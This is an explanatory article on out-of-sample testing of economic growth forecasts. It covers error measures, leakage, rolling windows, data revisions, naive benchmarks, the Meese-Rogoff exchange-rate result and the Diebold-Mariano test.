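# Out-of-sample validation of economic forecasts: controlled tests, reproducibility and free parameters

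## What is an out-of-sample test of an economic forecast?

An out-of-sample test scores a forecasting method only on outcomes that were not used to build it. Economists use such tests to judge how far to trust forecasts of inflation, unemployment or national income, because almost any method can be made to fit past data that its designer has already seen. Much of the debate about these tests concerns forecasts of GDP per capita about five years ahead. The best-known of these forecasts come from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). During the 2010s, a group of physicists in Rome reported slightly better results than the IMF with a far simpler method, based on a score called Economic Fitness that they compute from a country's exports by product. Researchers with a rival score ran their own tests and ranked Fitness last, so the dispute is partly about what makes a test fair.

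### GDP per capita, growth and the forecast horizon

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total income a country earns by producing goods and services in a given period, and GDP per capita is GDP divided by the population. If a country's prices doubled, it would look twice as rich even if its output had not changed. Statisticians therefore value every year's output at the prices of one reference year, which gives GDP in constant prices. Haircuts and rent, for example, cost much less in poor countries than in rich ones, so market exchange rates make poor countries look poorer than they are. Purchasing power parity (PPP) rates correct for this by converting currencies so that a given sum buys the same volume of goods in each country.

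The World Bank's *World Development Indicators* combine both corrections in a series measured in constant 2021 international dollars. The price comparison behind the series covered 176 countries. Statisticians estimate price levels for the others with a regression, so the recorded income level for some economies is partly the output of a model.

Forecasters usually predict growth rather than the level. The annualised growth rate is the constant yearly rate that would take GDP per capita from its starting to its ending value:

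$$g = \left(\frac{Y_{t+h}}{Y_t}\right)^{1/h} - 1$$

Here $Y_t$ is GDP per capita at the start and $h$ is the number of years. If a country goes from 10,000 to 12,000 dollars in five years, $g$ is $1.2^{1/5} - 1$, or about 3.7 percent a year. Dividing the 20 percent rise by five gives 4 percent, which is too high because each year's growth builds on the last. A forecast of 3 percent a year implies 11,593 dollars, so a miss of 0.7 points a year becomes an error of about 400 dollars per person after five years. A fixed PPP conversion factor cancels out of $g$, so it matters only when a method compares income levels across countries, as the Fitness method does.

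In the formula, $t$ is the forecast origin, the date someone makes the forecast, and $h$ is the horizon, how far ahead the forecast reaches. The IMF publishes new forecasts in its World Economic Outlook (WEO) twice a year, usually in April and October. They cover nearly all member countries and extend up to five years ahead for many indicators. According to the IMF's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the WEO database, each country team makes its own projections, then the IMF adds them up and sends the totals back to the teams, repeating the process until the numbers converge.

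A forecast of Austrian growth gives a simple example of origin and horizon. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) describes a simulated economy that takes in a few labour-market figures and one table of what each industry buys from the others in year $N$. The researchers run the simulation for twelve months without any data from year $N+1$, then compare its growth with the official figure for that year. The origin is the end of year $N$ and the horizon is one year.

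The paper's treatment of 2020 is more debatable. The model was set up on 2019 data and could not predict the pandemic, so the paper presents its forecast as the growth Austria would have had without one. That may be a sensible use of the model, but nobody can check the forecast, because there are no data for Austria without the pandemic. In an out-of-sample test, the 2020 error counts like any other unless the forecaster said beforehand which years would be excluded.

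### In-sample fit against an out-of-sample test

Suppose a country's GDP per capita grew by 1, 4, 2 and 3 percent in four successive years, and two forecasters must predict growth in the fifth. One predicts the average, 2.5 percent. The other fits a cubic curve, which has four adjustable coefficients and can therefore pass exactly through any four points. In-sample fit is how well a model matches the data used to estimate it. The curve has the better in-sample fit because it matches all four years exactly, while the average misses them by a mean of 1 percentage point. But the curve gives growth of 15 percent when extended to the fifth year. If the country then grows by 2 percent, the average is wrong by half a percentage point and the curve by 13.

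The curve failed because of overfitting: it fitted the noise in a small sample, and the noise did not repeat. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, gives the general form. An analyst has $n$ past cases, each with some observed features $x$ and an outcome $y$, and looks within a set of permitted rules $\mathcal{F}$ for the rule $f$ with the smallest average error:

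$$f^* = \underset{f \in \mathcal{F}}{\arg\min}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

The function $\ell$ measures how bad a prediction error is. Enlarging $\mathcal{F}$ gives the analyst more rules to choose from, which never increases the in-sample error but raises the risk of overfitting. To address this, the analyst divides the cases into a training set and a test set. The analyst finds $f^*$ on the training set, uses it to predict the outcomes in the test set, and averages the errors there. Liang likens this to testing a theory on a new dataset.

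Liang also concedes that economic models with only a few parameters do not strictly need the procedure, and that economists have typically judged such models by in-sample estimates of their error. This seems right for one small model specified in advance, but much less so when a researcher has tried dozens of small models and reports the one that fitted best, because the search then has the same effect as a large $\mathcal{F}$.

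In-sample fit sometimes cannot distinguish between methods. *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (2025) starts with a large number of rules for spotting a recession, all of which classify the training data perfectly. It tests several ways of choosing among them on past episodes outside the training data and keeps the way that does best. This is reasonable, but those episodes have then helped to build the method, so its score on them is no longer a clean out-of-sample result. A fair score has to come from recessions that were not used in the search.

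Liang notes that the error on a test set estimates performance on new data from the same distribution, meaning data that the same underlying process generates. Even a clean test set is therefore of limited use to a forecaster, because the process behind a national economy's data may change. This is partly why forecasters split their data by date, training on earlier years and testing on later ones, which at least exposes the method to whatever changed in between.

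### Backtests and forecasts published in advance

Most out-of-sample tests in economics are backtests. The researcher picks a past year as the forecast origin, say 2005, builds the forecast as if making it that year, and compares it with what happened by 2010. Economists often call this a pseudo-out-of-sample test, and Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe it as simulating how forecasts could have been made in "real time". Backtests are popular because anyone with a historical dataset can run one immediately, whereas records of published forecasts are scarce and a five-year forecast made today can't be scored until the early 2030s.

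The drawback of a backtest is that the person running it already knows the outcome. A researcher who sets a forecast origin in 2005 knows about the financial crisis of 2008, and may choose variables, countries or settings with that knowledge, perhaps without noticing. *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* (2025), a study of stock-price volatility, notes that true out-of-sample tests are often not feasible on a fixed dataset, and that simulated ones remain open to data mining, the practice of trying many specifications until one succeeds.

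The economist Milton Friedman (1966) argued in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* that predictions used to test a hypothesis need not be about the future. A theory may imply that something must have happened in 1906, and a search of the records can then confirm or contradict it. Friedman required, however, that the observations either not yet exist or be unknown to the person making the prediction. An obscure fact about 1906 can meet that condition, but the growth of China or Brazil since 1990 hardly can for anyone who works on economic growth. A backtest is therefore weaker evidence than a forecast published before the outcome, even when the arithmetic is identical.

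The WEO has the stronger kind of record. The IMF keeps its past forecasts for selected indicators back to April 1990, and each was published before the outcome could be known. A new method that is backtested and compared with the WEO therefore has an advantage that the error scores do not measure.

### Measuring the errors: MAE and RMSE

For each country the forecast error is the forecast growth rate minus the actual one, in percentage points. A test produces many such errors, and forecasters commonly reduce them to one number in either of two ways. With $e_i$ for the error in case $i$ and $n$ cases, the mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean squared error (RMSE) are:

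$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |e_i| \qquad\qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i^2}$$

MAE and RMSE are both in percentage points, and smaller is better for both, but they can rank two forecasters differently. Suppose Anna's errors on five countries are 0.5, −1, 1.5, −0.5 and 6 points, and Ben misses by 2 points every time. Anna's absolute errors add up to 9.5, so her MAE is 1.9. Her squared errors add up to 39.75, their mean is 7.95, and her RMSE is the square root of that, 2.82. Ben scores 2 on both measures, so Anna does better on MAE and Ben does better on RMSE. The difference comes from one country, where Anna's 6-point miss accounts for 63 percent of her total absolute error but 91 percent of her total squared error.

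The square of the RMSE equals the square of the MAE plus the variance of the absolute errors, which measures how much the misses vary in size. Ben's misses are all the same size, so his RMSE and MAE are equal. When misses differ in size, the RMSE is larger.

Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, argues that neither measure is inherently better and that the choice should depend on the likely distribution of the errors. If errors follow the normal bell curve, the model with the smallest RMSE is also the one most likely to have produced the data. If they follow the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails, the same holds for the MAE. Errors in growth forecasts have some very fat tails, since a civil war or a banking collapse can throw a forecast off by ten points, and this favors the MAE. But a government that borrowed on the strength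 of a forecast may care most about rare disasters, in which case the RMSE suits it better. Both measures also discard the sign of the error, so neither shows that Anna's forecasts were too optimistic by an average of 1.3 points.

MAE and RMSE also disagree in real results. *Economic Complexity* (Pietronero, Cristelli and colleagues, 2017) compares the Rome group's five-year growth forecasts with the IMF's. The group's basic method had an MAE of 2.01 percentage points against the IMF's 2.03, which is 1 percent lower, and an RMSE of 2.64 against 3.05, which is 13 percent lower. The average error was nearly the same, but the IMF's errors varied more in size and included some larger ones. A report that gave only the RMSE would therefore show a clear improvement where the MAE shows a near tie.

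### Why economists rely on these tests

A chemist who doubts a result can repeat the experiment, but economists have about 200 countries and one run of history, and they can rarely assign a growth policy to some countries and withhold it from others. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office counted 186 countries with WEO forecasts in 2014. The years from 1990 to 2025 contain only seven non-overlapping five-year windows, so there are at most about 1,300 outcomes. Many of those move together because the 2008 crisis and the pandemic struck most countries at once. The volatility study, by contrast, could include a new forecast for every stock on every trading day.

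Friedman thought the lack of controlled experiments in economics less fundamental than it looks. Astronomers cannot run them either, and no experiment controls everything, so controlled experiments differ from ordinary experience only in degree. Friedman argued that the lack of experiments does slow economics down, because the evidence that history happens to supply is hard to interpret and failed hypotheses are "seldom downed for good". Friedman also pointed out that if one hypothesis agrees with the known facts, infinitely many others do as well. Agreement with known facts therefore does little to show which hypothesis is right, and a test on unseen outcomes is one of the few ways left to rule some out.

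The Rome group took this idea furthest. In *Economic Complexity*, a later note with the same main title, Pietronero, Gabrielli and Zaccaria (2019) called controlled out-of-sample forecasting a very important "experimental" test of their whole methodology. They required the analyst to avoid arbitrary parameters "as much as possible", which they considered necessary for the analysis to be scientific and reproducible. They contrasted this approach with rival groups' regressions, which they thought had given contradictory results about the same algorithm. The cubic curve illustrates the reason for the requirement, since an analyst who adjusts a setting until the forecasts match the test years has used those years as training data.

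The paper does not define "controlled", but the natural reading is that the researcher controls what information the forecast may use. The word "experimental" can mislead here, because a chemist changes one thing and observes the result, whereas a forecaster only observes. Accurate forecasts from Economic Fitness would therefore not show that a country could grow faster by raising its Fitness. Liang makes the same distinction when arguing that a model of what causes development is worth more than one that only predicts which countries will escape poverty, since only the causal model helps a government bring development about.

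An out-of-sample test also evaluates all the parts of a forecasting method together. The Rome group's growth predictions combine the Fitness score with a separate procedure for finding past countries in a similar position, so a low error does not show which part was responsible. *Product Progression* (2021), a later paper in the same tradition, acknowledges that the predictive performance of such scores had not yet been tested directly. To bring "elements of falsifiability" to the comparison of models, it uses out-of-sample forecasts of industrial upgrading instead of GDP.

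## How is information from the future kept out of the test?

A backtest is useful only if each forecast uses no information that became known after its forecast origin. Forecasters call the use of later information leakage. Leakage usually makes a method look more accurate than it is, and researchers can't detect it from the error scores, so they follow a fixed procedure to prevent it.

### Moving the forecast origin forward

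Suppose a researcher has yearly GDP per capita for 150 countries from 1980 to 2025 and wants to test a method's five-year growth forecasts. The researcher picks an origin, say 2000, and estimates the method's coefficients using only data up to that year. The researcher then forecasts each country's growth from 2000 to 2005 and subtracts actual growth, which gives 150 errors. Next the researcher moves the origin to 2001, estimates the coefficients again with the extra year of data, and forecasts growth from 2001 to 2006. The researcher repeats these steps for each year up to 2020, the last possible origin because the data end in 2025. The 21 origins give 3,150 errors, which the researcher summarizes as an MAE or an RMSE.

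A test with one origin would be quicker, but its result would depend heavily on the year chosen. Almost any method would have overestimated growth from 2007 to 2012 because it would have missed the financial crisis. In *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019) criticise earlier comparisons of testing procedures for scoring the time-ordered test on a single split. Moving the origin makes the result depend less on any one year, although only five of the 21 forecast periods in the example do not overlap with one another.

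The condition also covers data preparation. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) warns of leakage through smoothing, normalisation and decomposition (splitting a series into parts such as trend and seasonal pattern). For example, smoothing GDP with a three-year centred average puts part of 2011's output into the figure for 2010. Researchers can avoid this by repeating the preparation at every forecast origin, using only the data available at that point. Pfarrhofer (2020), in *Forecasts with Bayesian vector autoregressions under real time conditions*, does this by rescaling each month's dataset separately.

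### Expanding and rolling windows

As the origin moves forward, the researcher has to decide whether to keep the oldest data. An expanding window keeps everything, so an origin in 2000 uses the years 1980 to 2000 and an origin in 2010 uses 1980 to 2010. A rolling window has a fixed length, so a twenty-year window would use 1980 to 2000 and then 1990 to 2010. The expanding window gives steadier estimates because it uses more data, while the rolling window adjusts faster if the economy has changed.

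*Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) gives an example with 500 observations whose mean shifts from $\mu_1$ to $\mu_2$ halfway through. Averaging all 500 gives a forecast about midway between the two means. This adds about $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2/4$ to the squared error compared with averaging only the last 250.

The short window also has a drawback, because it averages out less noise. If a country's average growth falls from 4 to 2 percent after 25 of 50 years, and growth in single years varies around the average with a standard deviation of 3 points, the 50-year average comes to about 3 percent, 1 point too high. Its expected squared error as an estimate of the new average is $1 + 9/50 = 1.18$, against $9/25 = 0.36$ for the last 25 years alone. If average growth had fallen by only half a point, the long window would have been off by a quarter of a point. Its expected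 squared error would have been $0.06 + 0.18 = 0.24$, making it the better choice.

Simulations in *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) fit this pattern. When nothing changed in the simulated economy, a rolling window did about as well as the full sample. After a sudden break or during a gradual drift, the ratio of its error to the full-sample error (1 means equal accuracy) could fall by at least 0.28. The choice may matter less on real data. A comparison of macroeconomic forecasting models in *Broken Adaptive Ridge in High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressions* (2026) reached identical conclusions with both kinds of window before the pandemic and slightly different ones after it. For five-year growth forecasts, where most countries have only a few decades of data, an expanding window seems the sensible default, with a rolling window as a check. A researcher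 could also tune the length of a rolling window until the results look good.

### Why shuffled cross-validation can mislead

Outside economics, the usual way to test a predictive model is K-fold cross-validation. The analyst shuffles the cases, splits them into (say) ten groups, and predicts each group with a model estimated on the other nine, so every case is used once for testing. But if the cases are years, shuffling puts later years into the training data for earlier ones. Filling in 2009 with a model estimated on 2008 and 2010 is much easier than forecasting 2009 from 2008.

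Cerqueira and colleagues evaluated eleven testing procedures on 62 real series. They applied each procedure to the first 70 percent of a series to estimate a model's error, then compared the estimate with the model's actual error on the last 30 percent. Shuffled cross-validation gave the best estimates on the half of the series that were stationary, meaning that their average and variability did not change over time. On the other half it was among the worst, and tests that held out later data did best. Cross-validation also tended to understate the error, whereas the time-ordered tests tended to overstate it. The series were half-hourly, hourly or daily, so the results apply to annual GDP only by analogy. But growth in many countries has shifted for decades at a time, which makes national income more like the non-stationary series.

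Leaked future information sometimes inflates test scores only slightly. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) compared shuffled and time-ordered tests on 14 datasets with real dates. The tasks were classification rather than forecasting, scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Shuffling inflated the score by 0.023 on average, and on only 57 percent of the datasets.

Cross-validation can also help choose a model's settings inside a time-ordered test. Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2020), in *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?*, forecast five macroeconomic variables over almost 40 years and compared several ways of choosing settings. Ordinary K-fold cross-validation was among the best on average. They applied it only to data from before each forecast origin and scored the models on forecasts of later months. Shuffling years to choose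 settings doesn't leak future information into the test, as long as all the shuffled years come before the forecast origin.

### Training, validation and test periods

Many methods have settings that ordinary estimation does not fix, such as how many variables to include or how strongly to shrink the coefficients towards zero. Choosing them on the test years would turn those years into training data, so the researcher divides the data into three periods instead of two. The researcher estimates coefficients on the training period, compares settings on the validation period, and scores the chosen version once on the test period.

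Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, show how to combine this with a moving origin. They forecast several quantiles of the change in the US unemployment rate one month ahead, using 130 monthly series that begin in 1960. The 95 percent quantile, for example, is the rise in unemployment that should be exceeded in only one month in twenty. Their neural network has settings for the number of layers, the width and shape of each layer, and the strength of the shrinkage. Trying the combinations took roughly 11,500 runs.

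Starting in January 1980, the researchers estimated each version on all data up to the current month, forecast the next month, added that month to the data and repeated the process. They chose the settings that gave the lowest error on forecasts for 1980 to 1999 and kept them fixed from 2000 to 2024, while still re-estimating the coefficients every month. They describe only the scores from 2000 onwards as genuine out-of-sample results.

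The researchers ranked the versions by complexity from 0 to 1. The version at 0 always forecasts the historical quantile, so it serves as a naive benchmark that needs almost no information. The version at 1 has no shrinkage. For the 95 percent quantile, the best level in the validation years was 0.1, with an average loss 20 percent below the benchmark's. In the test years, that level was 17 percent better than the benchmark. The best level in the test years was 0.2, which was 29 percent better, and a researcher who had used those years to choose the level would have reported that figure instead. Without shrinkage, the model was 30 percent worse than the benchmark.

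The gains for the median forecast were much smaller. The shrinkage level chosen on the validation years beat the benchmark by about 5 percent in the test years, not much more than the standard error, while the version without shrinkage was 50 percent worse. A version limited to linear relationships did about as well as the full network. The researchers conclude that shrinkage is essential in such models and that nonlinearity adds little.

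This design is harder to use for five-year growth forecasts. Chi and colleagues had 240 monthly outcomes from twenty years for choosing settings, but twenty years of five-year growth contain only four non-overlapping periods, and countries' outcomes within each period tend to move together. A researcher with so little validation data should choose among a handful of settings rather than thousands.

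### The overlap rule for long horizons

The division between past and future is obvious when forecasting one month ahead, but easier to get wrong when forecasting five years ahead. Suppose a researcher wants to forecast growth from 2010 to 2015 by estimating a model that links a country's position in one year to its growth over the next five. Each training example needs both the position and the growth that followed, so a forecaster in 2010 could have used only five-year periods that had ended by then. The latest of these starts in 2005.

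| Training example | Had it ended by 2010? | Years of growth shared with 2010–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2009 | Yes | 0 |
| 2005–2010 | Yes | 0 |
| 2006–2011 | No | 1 |
| 2007–2012 | No | 2 |
| 2008–2013 | No | 3 |
| 2009–2014 | No | 4 |

The mistake is easy to make because the natural way to store the data is one row for each country and starting year, with growth over the next five years in the last column. Keeping every row that starts before 2010 wrongly includes the starting years 2006 to 2009, whose five-year growth periods end after 2010. If the data begin in 1980, this leaves 30 starting years instead of the correct 26.

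Goulet Coulombe and colleagues measure growth in logarithms, as $(1/h)\ln(Y_{t+h}/Y_t)$, so growth over five years is the average of the five yearly rates. The periods 2009–2014 and 2010–2015 have four of those years in common, so their averages differ only by a fifth of the difference between growth in 2015 and growth in 2010. If a country grew by 1 percent in 2010 and 4 percent in 2015, the two averages differ by 0.6 points. A model trained on the 2009–2014 period therefore has most of the answer for 2010–2015 in its training data.

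The rule applies to every country in the training data as well as the one being forecast. For example, Peru's growth from 2009 to 2014 would help to predict Chile's from 2010 to 2015, because both countries export copper and its price affected both.

In their training formula, Chi and colleagues build the rule into the limit of the sum. Leaving out the shrinkage term, the coefficients they estimate at origin $T$ are:

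$$\hat\theta_T = \underset{\theta}{\arg\min} \sum_{t+h\,\le\,T} \ell\big(y_{t+h},\, f(x_t;\theta)\big)$$

$x_t$ holds the predictors at date $t$, and $y_{t+h}$ is the outcome $h$ periods later. The condition $t+h \le T$ excludes any example whose outcome lies beyond the origin $T$, which the looser condition $t \le T$ would let in. The same rule applies to choosing settings. If the first test forecast has its origin in 2010 and the horizon is five years, the researcher can compare settings only on forecasts whose outcomes were known by 2010, so the last validation origin is 2005. The procedures that Cerqueira and colleagues tested include one that similarly leaves an unused block of data between the training and test blocks.

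*Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) documents a related error with neural networks that learn from short overlapping sequences. When the programmer cuts the series into sequences before splitting it into training and test data, neighbouring sequences that share most of their values end up in both sets. The resulting bias was largest under ten-fold cross-validation.

### Data vintages and revisions

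A researcher can obey all these rules and still use information from the future, because statistical agencies revise past data. In 2022 the US Bureau of Economic Analysis initially estimated first-quarter growth at −1.4 percent, then revised it to −1.5 and later to −1.6. A data vintage is a dataset as it stood on a given date. *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (2026) describes the vintages kept by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, which include the advance, second and third estimates of US output along with later changes. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps a similar archive called ALFRED.

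Data revisions can be as large as the forecast errors being compared. *MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) cites earlier work in which the average absolute revision to US quarterly GDP growth was more than one percentage point at an annual rate. The review *Forecasting* (2020) warns that estimating a model on revised data may exaggerate how well it would have forecast at the time.

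International comparisons can also let in later information. The World Bank's current income series values output at 2021 prices, so a backtest that uses it to forecast from 2005 ranks countries by a price comparison made sixteen years later. Trade records also change as countries correct old reports or submit missing ones, so a score computed today from a country's 2005 exports can differ from one computed in 2005. Both problems affect the Fitness method more than a forecast from past growth alone.

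Agyekum and Obese (2026), in *Forecasting in the Fog*, measured the effect on forecasts of US inflation. They ran eight methods twice from 2007 onwards, once with each month's predictors as they stood when the inflation figure first came out, and once with today's revised data. They scored both sets of forecasts against the same revised inflation figures. These were the errors at a horizon of twelve months, in percentage points:

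| Method | RMSE with revised data | Rank | RMSE with real-time data | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 1.45 | 1 | 1.30 | 1 |
| Support vector regression | 1.67 | 2 | 1.68 | 2 |
| Elastic net | 1.77 | 3 | 2.00 | 5 |
| Regression on nine predictors | 1.78 | 4 | 2.17 | 8 |
| Random forest | 1.80 | 5 | 1.91 | 3 |
| Phillips curve (current inflation and unemployment) | 1.94 | 6 | 1.94 | 4 |
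| Regression on current inflation | 2.01 | 7 | 2.01 | 6 |
| No change in inflation | 2.14 | 8 | 2.14 | 7 |

The nine-predictor regression has a 22 percent larger error with real-time data and drops from fourth place to last. The three simplest methods barely change, because they use only consumer prices and unemployment, which agencies revise little. The nine-predictor regression also uses output, payrolls and a second price index, which agencies revise often.

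There are two reasons for caution about these numbers. First, Agyekum and Obese found that almost none of the gaps between real-time and revised errors were statistically significant, and the one exception looked to them like a numerical fault. The best method did better with real-time data than with revised data. Second, yearly inflation on the second price index is revised in the paper by up to 11 percentage points, which is more than that measure reached at any time in the period. These revisions look like an effect of changes in the index's base year. If they are, the penalty for the larger regression is probably overstated.

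Pfarrhofer's evidence on rankings is stronger. The study compares forecasting models of three sizes, some with fixed and some with drifting coefficients, on monthly vintages for the United States and the euro area. It then repeats the test on the final vintage, cut off at each forecast origin, and scores both sets of forecasts against that final vintage. In the United States, both tests rank the models in mostly the same order, especially after 2010. In the euro area, where figures come out later and less regularly, the small model with fixed coefficients ranks first at one month ahead on the final vintage but second to last on real-time data. For some periods, the two rankings are nearly opposite.

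At one year ahead, the rankings mostly agree in both regions, which suggests that missing and provisional figures matter less as the horizon grows. This is mildly reassuring for five-year forecasts. But Pfarrhofer's models use no export data or cross-country income levels, so the study can't show how much revisions to those would matter.

Many careful backtests ignore data revisions. Chi and colleagues call their forecasts after 1999 "fully real-time", but they also say their analysis leaves out revisions and differences in release dates. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) notes that a result that allows cross-validation for certain series does not justify using future vintages of the data.

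Even when a researcher uses data vintages, the recent figures at any forecast origin are provisional, while agencies have revised the older ones many times. A model estimated mostly on revised figures then makes its forecast from provisional ones. The 2020 review describes an alternative, which is to estimate the model on early releases throughout, so that the training data resemble the data used for the forecast.

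The researcher must also decide which version of the outcome to score forecasts against. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) notes that the choice is not obvious for GDP and uses the vintage from two quarters after the quarter being forecast. Carriero and colleagues use figures published about six months after the target date. Pfarrhofer uses the final vintage, which is closer to the truth but makes later revisions count as forecast errors.

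### What "controlled" requires

In a controlled comparison, every method forecasts the same target variable for the same countries from the same origins, using only data available on the same information date. If any of these differ, the difference may explain the result.

Suppose two methods each miss growth by 2 points in nine countries and by 12 points in a tenth, where a war breaks out. Both have an MAE of 3. If one method cannot forecast the tenth country because the country's export data are missing, its MAE falls to 2 even though its forecasts are no better. A comparison should therefore score both methods only on countries that both can forecast, and report which countries were dropped. It should also use the same forecast origins for both, because a test on 2010–2015 leaves out the crisis that a test on 2005–2010 includes.

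The researcher should also check that the methods share a target. If one method forecasts total GDP and another forecasts GDP per capita, converting between them requires a population forecast, which adds its own error. Even when the methods forecast the same variable, the researcher should score them all against the same vintage of the outcome data.

The test that Carriero and colleagues ran on their own model comes close to meeting these conditions. For each month from August 1999 to December 2024, they gave every model the data vintage published that month, which covered up to 123 US series, and measured each model's error relative to the same simple regression. They scored all the forecasts against the same figures from six months later and left out the same months in early 2020 for every model.

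They acknowledge that information from the future still enters in one way, because earlier researchers used the full revised sample to decide how to transform each series and which series to exclude. Two of the rival models were also pretrained on large collections of past data, which may have included some of the outcomes.

In a comparison with IMF forecasts, the hardest condition to meet is using only the information available when the IMF made its forecast. The October 2010 World Economic Outlook (WEO) appeared before anyone knew GDP or exports for the whole of 2010. A backtest with a 2010 origin that uses full-year figures therefore has several months of extra data. If those figures come from a current database, they also include more than a decade of revisions. For a fair comparison, the researcher would have to use data only through 2009, as it stood in October 2010.

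## When is one forecast really more accurate than another?

A method can have the lower error through luck, even in a fair comparison. The size of an error also means little by itself. A miss of 2 percentage points a year would be poor for a country whose five-year growth has always stayed between 1 and 2 percent, but good for an oil exporter whose growth has ranged from −5 to 10 percent.

### Naive benchmarks

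Forecasters therefore compare a method with a naive benchmark. Three benchmarks are common for GDP per capita. "No change" assumes zero growth. The last growth rate assumes that growth continues at its most recent pace. The historical average uses mean growth over all years up to the forecast origin. If a country has grown by 2 percent a year since 1980 and by 5 percent a year over the past five years, these benchmarks forecast 0, 5 and 2 percent. If growth then turns out to be 3 percent, they miss by 3, 2 and 1 percentage points.

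Researchers usually report the method's error as a ratio to the benchmark's error on the same cases:

$$r = \frac{\text{RMSE}_{\text{method}}}{\text{RMSE}_{\text{benchmark}}}$$

A ratio of 0.9 means that the method's RMSE is 10 percent lower, and a ratio above 1 means that the benchmark did better.

The ratio depends heavily on the benchmark. Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, replicated an evaluation of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the Philadelphia Fed's poll of economists about the US economy. From 1985 to 2007, the median forecast of output growth four quarters ahead had an RMSE of 1.76 points. That was 26 percent lower than the RMSE of a benchmark that leaves growth at its latest rate (a ratio of 0.74), but only 2 percent lower than that of an autoregression, which predicts growth from its own past values (0.98). Chance could easily explain the second gap.

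A benchmark that is weak for one variable may be strong for another. A forecast of no change is easy to beat for GDP per capita because most countries grow. For exchange rates, it is the toughest benchmark, ahead of a version that adds the average past change, according to an earlier review cited in *A New Perspective of the Meese-Rogoff Puzzle* (2025). Researchers should report the simple benchmark that is hardest to beat for their variable, and choose it before seeing the scores.

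### The exchange-rate models that lost to "no change"

The best-known case of economic models failing to beat a naive benchmark comes from exchange rates. In the 1970s, economists explained the dollar's value by differences between countries in money supply, income, interest rates and expected inflation, and their regressions fitted past data reasonably well. Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, tested three of these theories out of sample, along with several purely statistical models. The benchmark was a random walk, which treats changes in the exchange rate as unpredictable and so uses its current value as the forecast.

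Meese and Rogoff (1983) used monthly data from March 1973 to June 1981 for the dollar against the pound, the mark, the yen and a weighted average of currencies. Starting in November 1976, they moved the forecast origin forward one month at a time, re-estimated each model, and forecast one, three, six and twelve months ahead.

In the main comparison, no model had a lower RMSE than the random walk for any currency at any horizon. In a variant that replaced money supplies with price levels, the random walk's RMSE for the mark at twelve months was 12.98 percent. The three theories had RMSEs between 15.25 and 17.52 percent, or 1.17 to 1.35 times as large. Meese and Rogoff also tried other measures of money and expected inflation, and other ways to estimate the coefficients. A few variants beat the random walk, mostly by tiny margins and for only one currency or horizon. Some narrow wins are expected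 with so many attempts.

The theories forecast less accurately than the random walk, even though Meese and Rogoff gave them the actual later values of money supplies, incomes and interest rates, which no real forecaster has. Bad forecasts of those variables therefore can't explain the result. The random walk wasn't accurate either, with an RMSE of 18.3 percent for the yen at twelve months.

Meese and Rogoff offer sampling error as one explanation. The random walk fixes every coefficient at zero. If the true coefficients are small, the noise from estimating them can reduce accuracy more than including them improves it. Meese and Rogoff thought this could explain the failure of the statistical models better than that of the theory-based models, because the theory-based models still forecast less accurately than the random walk when most of their coefficients were taken from economic theory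 and earlier studies instead of estimated.

Later work was less critical of the models. In a follow-up, *Was it Real?*, the same two economists introduced a test that remains valid for overlapping long-horizon forecasts and found that the models did "somewhat less badly" in the early 1980s. Engel, Mark and West, in *Exchange Rate Models Are Not as Bad as You Think*, argued that beating a random walk is too strict a condition for accepting a model. They also found that models forecast better over long horizons and when estimated on many countries together. Their objection to the random-walk condition is reasonable for judging whether a theory is true, but someone who needs a forecast still has no reason to use a model that is less accurate than a forecast of no change.

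### The Diebold-Mariano test

Meese and Rogoff did not need a significance test, because a model with a higher error than the benchmark can't be significantly better than it. When a method does have the lower error, the usual check is a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed in 1995. For each of $P$ forecast dates, the researcher calculates both methods' losses, such as their squared errors, and subtracts one from the other:

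$$d_t = L(e_{1,t}) - L(e_{2,t}), \qquad \bar d = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{t=1}^{P} d_t$$

A positive $d_t$ means that method 1 did worse on date $t$. If the methods are equally accurate in the long run, the expected loss difference is zero, but its mean $\bar d$ in any one sample will differ from zero by chance. The standard error measures how much. The test statistic is the mean divided by its standard error:

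$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2/P}}$$

Researchers reject equal accuracy at the 5 percent level when the value is beyond ±1.96, because equally accurate methods would produce such a value in only about one sample in twenty. The test uses only the errors, so it works as well for forecasts based on IMF staff judgement as for those from a regression. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) lists the test's main assumptions, which are that the loss difference has stable statistical properties over time and that its values at distant dates are nearly unrelated.

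The difficult part is $\hat\sigma^2$. If the loss differences were independent, it would simply be their variance. But five-year forecasts from 2010 and 2011 share four years of outcomes, so one bad year affects both. For a horizon of $h$ periods, Diebold and Mariano therefore add the covariances between loss differences up to $h-1$ dates apart:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_j$$

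Here $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the loss differences and $\hat\gamma_j$ is the covariance between loss differences $j$ periods apart. The sum stops at $h-1$ because forecasts made $h$ or more periods apart share no outcomes.

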